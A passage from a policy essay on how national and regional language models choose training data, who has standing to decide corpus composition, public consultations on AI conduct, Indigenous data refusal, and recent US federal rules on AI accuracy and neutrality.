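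TildeOpen's results were split in a similar way. Its developers compared it with Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. TildeOpen did better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (99.0% to 95.7%) and at reading comprehension (84.7% to 79.5%). Gemma did better on the translated knowledge exam (69.3% to 59.9%) and on school exams in their original languages (71.2% to 66.6%). Gemma's average rank over the five tests was slightly better than TildeOpen's.

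When people checked the models' writing, TildeOpen made far fewer mistakes, up to ten times fewer per 100 words than Gemma 2 in languages with less available text. That is a large improvement for someone who wants a letter in correct Latvian, and Tilde achieved it mostly by changing the proportions of publicly available text in the training data. A model's knowledge seems to depend more on the total amount of text it was trained on, in any language. A small project can therefore improve fluency in its speakers' language with far fewer resources than it would need to improve knowledge.

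### Which target each one pursued

None of the projects kept to a single target. Apertus has national funding and emphasizes sovereignty, but its corpus represents the web as it is, apart from the sites that opted out. The team applied its ideals through filtering and post-training. It removed the 5% of documents that software rated most toxic, but only in nine of the corpus's roughly 1,800 languages. Those nine include German, French and Italian but not Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language.

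For post-training, the developers wrote the Swiss AI Charter and used other open-weight models to evaluate Apertus's answers against it, with no direct human feedback. Schlag says the charter reflects "our current view" of how AI should behave, presumably meaning the team's view. Most of the companies he lists as makers of open-weight models are Chinese or American, so the evaluating models were probably foreign. That is an odd way for a sovereign model to acquire its values, though the charter is local and public.

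GPT-NL pursues the jurisdictional target more consistently than the others. Its text comes largely from Dutch institutions, and its developers interpreted those institutions' rights strictly. But more than half of its training text was English, because the developers thought Dutch alone could not support a capable model. Its ideal concerns how developers obtain text rather than what the text contains. Under that ideal, developers ask writers' representatives first and pay them.

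TildeOpen's developers aimed for language coverage and used web text largely as they found it, except in Russian. They filtered the Russian text with blocklists, including a list of banned websites from Latvia's media regulator, and still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what was left. To keep out a state's view of the world, they sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the documents. But filtering by topic would remove critics' writing along with propaganda, including work by Russian speakers in Riga who oppose the war and by gay Russians describing their own lives. Deleting this writing to counter a government that suppresses it leaves the same gap in the model as the suppression does.

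### Whether general models make these projects unnecessary

The most serious objection to national models is that the leading general ones serve people better. There is good evidence for this in Dutch. NARRATE, a European research project, tested open models on knowledge of the Netherlands and Belgium. Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma models did best, while several models from the French company Mistral scored close to chance, so being European was no advantage. Some models with 3 billion parameters beat Mistral's with 24 billion. The researchers concluded that the pretraining corpus matters more than size or post-training. GPT-NL's own product manager, Saskia Lensink, and a Flemish colleague also told the Dutch language authority that most models already understand and write Dutch quite well, according to The Low Countries.

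Supporters of GPT-NL reply that it was never meant to compete as a general chatbot. IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* describes a model for government, finance, health care and defence, where reliability and control often matter more than flexibility. That is reasonable, but the model still has to do this narrower work well. One of its three main tasks is answering questions from documents. On an English test of finding answers within 4,096 tokens of text, an unfinished version scored 0.52 and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.77. Municipalities will learn more from the trials now under way than from this benchmark, but the result doesn't suggest that narrowing the model's purpose has solved the problem.

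Control has become a more pressing reason for building national models. In June 2026, users in the Netherlands and elsewhere abruptly lost access to Anthropic's Fable model, which set off the Dutch debate that Keller joined. But a ministry is equally protected from losing access if it runs any model on its own machines, including a downloaded copy of Qwen or Gemma.

Documentation is a stronger argument for national and regional models. Nobody outside Alibaba or Google can say which people's writing shaped Qwen or Gemma, or rerun the training with a different mix to see what changes. Researchers can do both with Apertus, and in December 2026 the OpenEuroLLM consortium published another model, Prelude 9B, on similar terms. It comes with its code, training logs and much of its data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026). Such openness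 is valuable whether or not a model wins benchmarks, but GPT-NL has been slower to provide it. Keller complained that no one with access had described the model's performance on the record, and the public version was expected only at the end of 2026, according to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL*.

General models still serve speakers of some languages badly. Tilde cites a finding that mainstream models such as Llama 3 make a linguistic error in about one word in six when writing freely in the Baltic and Slavic languages examined. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and newer general models have very likely closed some of the gap. They are less likely to have done so for Latgalian, which has very little text, or for commercially neglected languages such as Lao and Khmer.

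General models lack some local text even for well-served languages. NARRATE's researchers found that models did much better on material from Belgian books than on Belgian government and statistical data. Council minutes like those the Dutch team collected could fill such a gap without anyone training a model from scratch. The SEA-LION team took this cheaper approach and continued pretraining other developers' open models on regional text. A Dutch team could do the same with the 36 billion Dutch tokens that GPT-NL's makers have put in the public corpus. It would get a more knowledgeable model, but one already trained on a large body of text whose writers nobody asked for permission.

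## Who has a claim to choose

The Swiss, Dutch and Latvian teams picked their own target populations, and hardly anyone in those populations had a say. A vote by the people concerned seems fairer, but someone would have to decide who those people are before it could be held.

### The boundary problem

A group cannot settle by vote who is entitled to vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name Frederick Whelan gave it in 1983. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, quotes Whelan's conclusion that democracy "cannot be brought to bear on the logically prior matter" of who makes up the group.

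Suppose a developer wants to ask Scots speakers how much Doric its corpus should contain. It has to decide whether to include people in Glasgow, whose Scots is different, and the grandchildren of Aberdeenshire emigrants in Canada. It could hold a preliminary vote on that, but that vote would need an electorate too. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, warns that this leads to an infinite regress.

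An existing electorate can enlarge itself, but the decision still belongs to the people who can already vote. Baum (2020) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted that every people could define itself, however narrowly. The political scientist Robert Dahl replied that, by this standard, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the 18th century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Song builds on Dahl's reply, treating democracy as a set of values as well as a set of procedures. The main value is equality, and a boundary can be judged unjust by that value even if no vote drew it. This gives people a reason to object when only a model's engineers decide whose writing it learns from. Equality is less helpful in the Glasgow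 case, because the developer could include or exclude Glaswegians without treating anyone as an inferior.

Miller thinks theorists have made the problem harder by asking only who should vote. It also matters where a decision applies and which issues the group may decide. Oxford's city council decides on rubbish collection but not on health services, and that isn't obviously undemocratic. If the voters, the territory and the issues don't match, any of the three can change. A developer could let more people vote, offer its model in fewer places, or let voters make only some decisions, such as which Scots spellings a filter should treat as errors.

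### Everyone affected, or everyone subject

Theorists have proposed two main rules for who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes everyone the decision binds. These rules lead to very different results when a company builds a model in one country and people use it all over the world.

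| Decision about a model built in the United States | Who is affected | Who is subject to it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's filter removes most Scots text | Scots speakers, and users of any language that gets more tokens as a result | Nobody outside the company |
| A Kenyan agency uses the model to sort benefit claims | Claimants, their families and taxpayers | Claimants, but to the agency and not the developer |
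| Congress passes a law on training data | Users everywhere | Developers that American law can reach |

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that the all-affected principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible agenda would probably affect, because otherwise the electorate and the decision would each depend on the other. That would give everyone in the world a vote on everything. Goodin thinks that including people with no stake would do no harm, because they would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. This argument works badly for a corpus with a fixed number of tokens, because tokens that go to Scots can't go to Bengali. Almost every voter would have a reason to vote against Scots, and its speakers would be outvoted.

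Miller's more basic objection is that having a lot at stake doesn't by itself entitle anyone to decide. Job candidates care a great deal about who gets the job and can demand a fair hearing, but nobody puts them on the selection committee. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, similarly concludes that the all-affected principle bears more on how to decide than on who should. On this view, the data team owes the farmer near Aberdeen proper consideration, which it doesn't currently give, but not a vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* asks why votes should be equal if they rest on interests, when interests differ. If votes were weighted by interest, a Scots speaker would deserve more votes on the Scots filter than someone in Ohio.

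Miller thinks the all-subjected principle has a better rationale because people who must obey a rule risk domination and need a way to resist it. But people seldom have to obey a chatbot. The farmer can ignore it, so the principle gives him no say in the filter. It does give the Kenyan claimants a say, through their own government, in whether an agency uses the model and on what terms.

Neither rule fits a model well. The all-affected principle gives the farmer a vote that would count for little among billions of others, and the all-subjected principle gives him none. Miller admits that the all-subjected principle can be too strict. He thinks neighbours should have a say in a residents' association's plans to plant trees, even though the association can't compel them to do anything. The political scientist Archon Fung, whom Miller quotes, would let people influence any organisation whose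 actions "regularly or deeply" affect them. Fung's version seems the most usable for language models, because it would cover people who rely on a model in their own language and people about whom officials make decisions using the model, without covering everyone on Earth.

### Five claimants

Valentini doubts that there is a general rule for who should decide, because the answer depends on the purpose of the activity. If so, different people may have good claims to different parts of the choice.

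Developers can appeal to ownership and to competence. Valentini gives everyday examples of both. Marc decides which charity gets his money because it is his, and a lecturer sets the exam for a course because that arrangement tends to produce good exams. A company pays for the computers and knows how to train a model, but it did not write the text. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues for public control partly on the grounds that society as a whole produces the data. The company's competence also has limits. In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, write that developers are unlikely to be competent in most of the languages in their training data. An engineer who is the best person to set a deduplication rule may still be a poor judge of whether a Doric post is badly written. The AI theorist Eliezer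 Yudkowsky, quoted by Baum, thought programmers don't deserve "to cast a vote larger than anyone else" on how an AI behaves.

States have a claim to choose because they have laws and elections. Song argues that the state is the right unit for democracy because it protects equal rights, sustains some solidarity among strangers, and lets voters know who represents them. No other claimant can offer all of this. But states often don't match the languages people speak. Some languages cross borders, as Lao does, and in former colonies the official language is often still the colonial one, which mainly the educated elite use, according to Smart and colleagues. A Nigerian government that works in English may not be a good judge of how much Hausa a corpus needs. The decisions of a state that hosts the largest developers also affect billions of people who can't vote there.

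Speakers of a language can claim authorship, because individuals among them wrote the texts and generations of them made the language. They also suffer most when a model handles it badly, and are the first to notice. Some communities hold that they own their language, including its uses, and some Indigenous communities think of it as belonging to the land, according to Smart and colleagues. But the boundary problem of deciding who gets a say remains, though it is smaller for one language than for the whole world. It is often unclear who can speak for a language community. Languages may have no agreed borders or even an agreed name, and people can feel strongly attached to one that nobody speaks fluently any more. A society of Doric poets might want careful literary spelling in the corpus, but not a farmer's forum posts.

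Users can influence the choice without a vote by switching to another model. Baum counts markets among the ways of turning individual preferences into a collective result, and a company whose model is bad at Swahili may lose Swahili-speaking customers. But markets do nothing for people whom no company serves. Users also can't see what a corpus contains, and they aren't the only people with an interest in the choice. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Driving faster gets the passengers there sooner, but other people breathe the exhaust. In one study, the way a self-driving car was programmed changed its energy efficiency per mile by 13%. Users can also teach a system unwanted behavior. Microsoft built a chatbot named Tay to learn from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon taught it to post obscenities.

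The last claimant is humanity as a whole, because the leading models affect almost everyone. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that AI companies use their own products to consult people worldwide within months. Participants would then hold discussions online, followed by citizens' assemblies in as many countries as possible and finally a global assembly. OpenAI alone had more than a billion monthly users by June 2026, so it could reach more people than any government.

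Song rejects a worldwide electorate because political equality is hard to achieve in a very large group and depends on people who care enough about each other to listen. Small groups would probably fare badly in such an electorate. Miller notes that adding a minority to an electorate may leave the result unchanged, or even harden the majority against that minority. Landemore acknowledges that the AI systems summarising people's answers would not be neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey and found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. A model trained on a skewed corpus might carry that skew into its summary of humanity's views on how to fix the corpus.

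Some of these claims are compatible. Speakers could decide what counts as good writing in their language, while the developer decides how to remove duplicates and a legislature sets limits on both. But dividing a fixed number of tokens among languages is a single decision, and giving more to one language leaves less for the others. Letting more people take part in that decision requires a procedure.

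### Whose views, measured how, combined how

Baum identifies three questions that any such procedure has to answer: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into one result (aggregation). His main point is that designers have to answer all three before the process starts. They can't leave the questions to the AI or the participants, because the answers either would give depend on how the designers set up the process.

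Deciding who has standing to choose raises the boundary problem again, with some extra cases. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. They write little of the web and can't vote, but they will live longest with however models change their language. The same is true of people not yet born.

How a developer measures people's views matters because people don't have one fixed set of them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present. Depending partly on the method, the yearly discount ranged from minus 6%, meaning that people valued later gains more, to infinity, meaning that they didn't value later gains at all. Similarly, a survey might find that bilingual Scots want much more Scots in the training data, while usage logs show the same people typing to chatbots in English. A developer relying on the logs would cut Scots. But people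 may be typing in English because the chatbot is bad at Scots, in which case the developer would be measuring the effect of its own earlier choice.

Aggregation can fail even when everyone's views are clear. Suppose three delegates vote on how to divide a corpus among a hundred languages. One speaks English, which has the most text. Another speaks Bengali, which has many speakers and relatively little text. The last speaks Estonian, which has few speakers but plenty of text for its size. If each wants the largest share for their own language, they will rank the options like this:

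| Delegate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | By available text | By speakers | Equal shares |
| Bengali | By speakers | Equal shares | By available text |
| Estonian | Equal shares | By available text | By speakers |

Two of the three delegates prefer dividing by text to dividing by speakers, two prefer dividing by speakers to equal shares, and two prefer equal shares to dividing by text. Each option loses to another, so the winner depends on the order in which the chair calls the votes. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Asking how strongly each delegate feels could settle the choice, but then someone has to compare how strongly different people feel.

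Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could deliberately shift a society's overall values to bias the AI systems built to follow them. The more closely a developer promises to follow public opinion, the stronger the incentive to distort it.

### Letting participants decide about data

BigScience, an open research project that released the multilingual model BLOOM in 2022, gave its participants more control over training data than any company has given the public. More than 1,000 people from 60 countries took part over a year. The organisers began with eight widely spoken languages, then added others recommended by people who worked on them. Any group of three or more participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide how the team processed them. *The BigScience ROOTS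 Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting corpus, which came to 1.6 terabytes and included 46 human languages.

The rule for adding languages is sensible because it puts someone who can read the text in charge of it, but it is an odd way to decide who has standing to choose. A language got in if three of its speakers had heard of the project and had time to spare, so the rule favoured languages with researchers. Nobody asked other speakers whether they agreed.

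BigScience's data governance group tried to account for people who weren't taking part in the project. Jernite and colleagues took their starting values from the project's working documents. They worried that this would favour the participants' interests, so they compared the list with human rights treaties. The treaties were an imperfect guide, partly because human rights law has mostly concerned a state's obligations to individuals, whereas companies, communities and states all handle language data. They therefore added the principles that local people's understanding of a value should take precedence in local decisions, and that the list should change as participants ask for changes.

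The group's plan splits control among several parties. The people or organisations with rights in a text decide whether to share it. Hosts in different parts of the world store the texts, preferably close to the people who supplied them, so that hosts and suppliers work under similar laws and customs. Developers apply to a host for access. Each party has to pass on the conditions set by the one before, so a newspaper that allows only research use can bind a developer it has never dealt with. Developers can't share copies and may have to fetch a fresh version after a fixed time. If a host removes a text on request, later training runs should exclude it too.

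The plan gives people real authority over data, but mostly those who hold legal rights in a text. Someone who speaks a language but has published nothing in it has to rely on the advocacy groups that advise the stewardship organisation. The plan also makes outside scrutiny harder. If nobody may copy the data, other researchers can't easily repeat an experiment, and Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that reproducible research can conflict with honouring removal requests. The paper proposes this structure but doesn't test it.

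### Letting participants decide about conduct

Public consultations run by AI companies have had a different subject. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write principles for a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool where people propose statements and vote on each other's. The researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and off-topic statements.

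The researchers did not simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into groups according to how they voted, which gave two groups, and scored each statement s by multiplying the shares of the groups that agreed with it:

score(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that 86% of each group accepts scores 0.74. A statement that 95% of group A and 60% of group B accept scores only 0.57, even if A is twice as large as B, so that 83% of all participants agree with it. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would have been included. This scoring partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority". But it protects only groups that the software finds. A minority that voted like everyone else on most statements would have had no protection on the one where it differed.

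Huang and colleagues are unusually open about their own choices. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, treats competence as a boundary problem of its own, since someone has to decide how much knowledge a voter needs. Huang and colleagues also wrote 21 sample statements to get people started, seven of them based directly on Anthropic's existing principles. They set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as the company's.

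The researchers then trained two models on the same pretraining data, changing only the list of principles each model followed. They had removed one participant's proposal, "The AI should be up to date with all current events", because changing a list of principles couldn't achieve it. The public therefore had a say in how the model should behave but not in what data it was pretrained on.

The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained to follow the public's list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and was about as good at mathematics and general knowledge. Its answers represented American political opinion slightly worse, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more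 often declined to give an opinion. The public seems to have wanted an assistant that stayed out of politics, which in Pitkin's terms would act for the public without resembling it.

Landemore takes the bias scores as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. Baum gives a reason for caution. Claiming that a crowd gives better results requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd, and here the standard was a bias test written by researchers. It is encouraging that the public's principles did well on that test, but this doesn't show that public input would be worth having if it did badly.

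Later consultations have been larger, but the participants have decided less.

| Consultation | Who took part | What participants could decide |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience, 2021–22 | Over 1,000 volunteers, mostly researchers, from 60 countries | Languages, sources and rules for access to data |
| Meta's forum on harassment in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Advice on conduct on Meta's platform |
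| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Principles for an experimental model's conduct |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten funded teams from nearly 1,000 applicants | Nothing directly, since the teams designed ways to ask the public |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people each time, in several countries | Advice on matters such as openness with users and cultural sensitivity |
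| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Nothing, since an AI interviewer asked about their uses and hopes |

Among these, only BigScience let participants choose training text. The reasons are partly practical. A company can rewrite a list of principles and retrain on it fairly cheaply, but a new corpus requires a new pretraining run. It is also easier to ask someone whether a chatbot should be polite than whether the threshold for Swahili should be higher.

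### Whether participation is only for show

Critics suspect that companies run these exercises to look democratic. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* says that AI companies seek legitimacy by invoking democratic values. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder, which *The Right to AI* applies to AI. On the lowest rungs, officials manipulate people or tell them what is going to happen. On the middle rungs, officials ask for people's views but are free to ignore them. Citizens share or hold the power to decide only near the top.

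Most of the corporate consultations fall in the middle of this scale. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, writes that it never came close to what the company's reach could support. In January 2026, more than two years after the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, written by a small internal team with contributions from the model and a few outside experts. That counts against the idea that a successful trial leads naturally to shared power. However, Huang and colleagues published their data and described their work as a small and imperfect step, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) treats both their experiment and Meta's forums as early steps towards more demanding forms, for which it defines a series of levels. An experiment whose limits are openly acknowledged isn't a sham unless the company later cites it as a mandate.

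*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) suggests a more basic problem than companies' motives. Developers train a foundation model for no particular use, so that others can adapt it for many. The paper argues that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a model intended for everyone, because nobody knows in advance what people will use it for. It recommends moving participation to settings where the use is clear. People in a field such as health care or journalism could develop shared tools and rules, and the people affected by a particular application could help shape it.

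This advice is good for most decisions about conduct but less satisfying for a corpus, because a community that joins at the later stages has to work with what pretraining has left out. Continued pretraining, which the SEA-LION team used for Khmer, Burmese and Lao, offers a partial solution. Speakers could govern a body of text in their own language, and decide who may use it to adapt which general model, without having to win a global vote on the whole corpus.

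*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues for a different remedy, procedures that let people outside a company challenge its decisions and get a response. This takes less public effort than a vote, since only people with a complaint need to act. A Scots speaker could show that a filter had removed most Scots text and demand a reason. For that to work, companies would have to disclose what their filters remove, which most don't.

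### Refusing to take part

Some groups would rather keep their text out of the corpus, and refusing is also a way of exercising authority. It may be the easiest kind to justify, because a group that withholds its own text is mostly deciding about something it made, while a group that wants a larger share of the corpus is asking others to give up some of theirs.

Indigenous peoples have developed this idea furthest, under the name of data sovereignty. The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which an international group of researchers published in 2020, include the authority of Indigenous peoples to control data about them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud. It collected about 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days and used it to build speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language.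 It has declined to make the recordings freely available. Te Hiku regards itself as their guardian, not their owner, and its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), allows others to use them only in ways that respect Māori values and benefit Māori people.

Such licences fill a gap in copyright law. If a national broadcaster recorded an elder's stories in 1960, it may own the recording, leaving the elder's community with no ownership. The BigScience plan, by Jernite and colleagues, would let data suppliers use their own licences, such as a Māori data sovereignty licence, when the law misrepresents their values.

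Other groups refuse because they fear surveillance or exploitation, a worry that Chasalow and Levy raise alongside the "Please Don't Include Us" workshop. More data about a group makes systems work better on its members, which helps them only if the systems serve their interests.

A community that refuses to share its texts keeps its own language badly served by the model. Suppose a language has 50 million tokens on the open web and its speakers hold another 150 million in a community archive. If a developer limits itself to ten passes over the text, it can train on 500 million tokens without the archive and two billion with it. Without the archive, the model will still answer questions about the community, using whatever missionaries, tourists and officials have written. Indigenous peoples already face this choice on Wikipedia, which has little material about them. Jernite and colleagues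 note that some fear exploitation if they share more, because the site's open licence limits contributors' control over their work.

Critics usually reply that including a community in the data without giving it control is extraction. Smart and colleagues argue that technologists treat language as a raw material for models and lose sight of the people who speak it, and that wealthy companies that employ few speakers collect most of it. They want collectors to work with communities from the start, and they quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's criticism of "happy talk", which celebrates cultural difference without challenging inequality. On this view, a higher representation ratio isn't a benefit in itself, because a company can build a product from a community's recordings and sell it back to them, leaving the community with a service but without its bargaining power.

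This argument is more convincing when the community has another way to get the technology. Te Hiku had an audience, technical staff and a language that many New Zealanders want to revive, so when it refused, Māori people built the tools themselves. A community without those resources may get no tools at all. Refusing is also easier to reverse than agreeing, because a trained model keeps what it has learned, as GPT-NL's makers found. That favours refusing when in doubt, except where a language is disappearing. Smart and colleagues report that more than half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are endangered, and some may disappear before a community that refused can change its mind.

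The boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the group that decides, also applies to refusal. A person can withhold a diary without consulting anyone, but a council of elders that withholds a language also decides for young people in the city who would like a chatbot that speaks it. Those who want to take part can still write in public, which makes the refusal incomplete. A licence doesn't bind a developer who never signed it. If someone has posted songs covered by the licence on a video site, a crawler can collect them there, and the community's refusal will hold only if the developer chooses to respect it or the law requires it to.

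## The political contests over curation standards

Governments can regulate models' training data or output, and China and the United States have both made such rules since 2023. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, has promised to rewrite the text used to train his models, and others are trying to change web content before developers collect it. Some of these efforts change the training data, while others affect only the models' answers.

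### From federal purchasing to consumer protection

The American effort began with Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It bars federal agencies from buying language models that break two "unbiased AI principles". A model must answer factual questions truthfully and be a neutral tool that doesn't favour "ideological dogmas". The order cites Google's pictures of non-white Founding Fathers as an example of what it is meant to prevent.

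The order appeals to what is true about the world, but it also lists ideas that count as ideological. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), quote the list in joint comments to the Federal Trade Commission: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Whether employers show unconscious bias is partly a factual question that psychologists study, so a model that reports their findings could meet the order's standard of truth and still seem ideological. The list also includes only ideas from one side of American politics.

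In December 2025 the president's budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance required AI contractors to document and disclose more about their systems, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then drafted a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

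The March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a system followed the principles. The June draft, as the law firm Jenner & Block points out, required them to "ensure" it. However, the June draft no longer named diversity, equity and inclusion as a forbidden dogma. In a passage quoted by the law firm Venable (2026), it also forbade contractors to embed partisan judgments in a model's output through "training data selection", fine-tuning or system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

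Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order's example was Colorado, whose 2024 AI act imposed broad duties on companies to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, meaning that they affect one group more harshly than others, whether or not anyone intends it.

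### The FTC's reasoning

The FTC issued its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July 2026, by a vote of two to none. The law firm summary Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument, which runs as follows:

1. AI companies tell customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as faithfully and accurately as the technology allows.
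2. Customers therefore reasonably expect accurate answers.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards a goal users didn't request and wouldn't expect may be deceiving them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. Ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology don't count.
4. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but the disclosure has to be prominent and lasting enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service isn't enough.
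5. Obeying a state law is no defence. The FTC Act doesn't expressly override state law, but a state law that requires a company to deceive people conflicts with it and gives way.

The FTC's main example is a hypothetical company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". This closely resembles training on a corpus that represents the world as it ought to be. The FTC wouldn't forbid such a corpus, but it would treat the resulting model as deceptive unless the developer announced what it had done.

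The theory fits some cases better than others. A chatbot trained to report that Black and white Americans died at the same rate in 1880 would mislead anyone who asked. But the activists who demanded equal insurance benefits weren't asking for false figures, and Colorado's law likewise covered decisions such as hiring and lending. A decision to lend, unlike a forecast that the applicant will repay, is neither true nor false, so a rule about lending needn't alter any truthful output.

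Colorado had repealed the provisions that started the dispute before the FTC acted, as Sequeira (2026) reported in July in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) cites the replacement law, enacted on 14 May. The FTC objects to that law too, because it could make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products.

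### Objections to the proposal

The three digital rights groups argue that developers have no unaltered model to return to. They write that a language model is accurate, in the strict technical sense, when it matches the probabilities of the language it learned from, and those can differ from the truth. A model also needs post-training before it is much use, and every method of post-training involves choices about which answers are better. The law firm ZwillGen makes the same point in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

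The groups argue that choosing what a model is trained on and how it answers is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as protected expression. They ask readers to imagine an agency requiring any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. A later FTC could use the same power against models' answers on climate science or vaccines. But the groups accept that the government may generally choose what kind of model it buys, so their objection hardly applies to the purchasing order.

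Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements and leaving editorial judgment alone. Critics doubt that any such statements are at issue. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, points out that the FTC's earlier AI cases concerned deceptive claims about the products. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that correcting for bias makes a system less accurate. If a corpus under-represents a group, better coverage of that group may well make predictions about its members more accurate.

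Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that the proposal doesn't clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives", and that a business that adapts someone else's model could be liable for features it can't control. Some companies may still welcome the proposal as protection against differing state laws.

Disclosure is the most defensible part of the proposal. A company that advertised a neutral assistant while secretly training it to favour a party would be deceiving its customers, whatever anyone thinks of neutrality. Rogers asked developers to announce their policies for a similar reason. But the proposal covers only deliberate steering. C4's block list was a crude attempt to keep out obscenity, and the English filter that drops a Doric post has no ideological aim. The FTC seems unlikely to take an interest in either, although both changed whom a corpus represented.

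### After the comments closed

The clearest change since the FTC's comment period ended on 31 July has been in the contract clause. The GSA's June draft drew more than 75 comments, many hostile. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the data company Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the rule, and that a contractors' coalition wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". A firm that resells access to another company's model has no say in that model's corpus. The Business Software Alliance asked the GSA to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts. A coalition led by EPIC, a privacy group, wanted the principles removed because the draft didn't explain how a developer should implement or measure "historical accuracy" or "objectivity".

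The GSA gave way on much of this at the end of September. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to give accurate and objective answers to factual questions. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, which let it take effect on 19 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) found that commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

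The June draft told developers what not to put into a model. The final clause still extends the duty to the corpus through the word "train", but the government will judge compliance by the model's answers. It may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in a model's output.

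One provision of the clause concerns training data directly, defining a "fully open model" as one whose training data, code and parameters anyone can inspect. Apertus would probably qualify. Contractors must pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down for models that publish only their weights, but not for fully open models. The clause doesn't require anyone to check whose writing a fully open model learned from, although inspectors could find out.

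### Measuring a chatbot's politics

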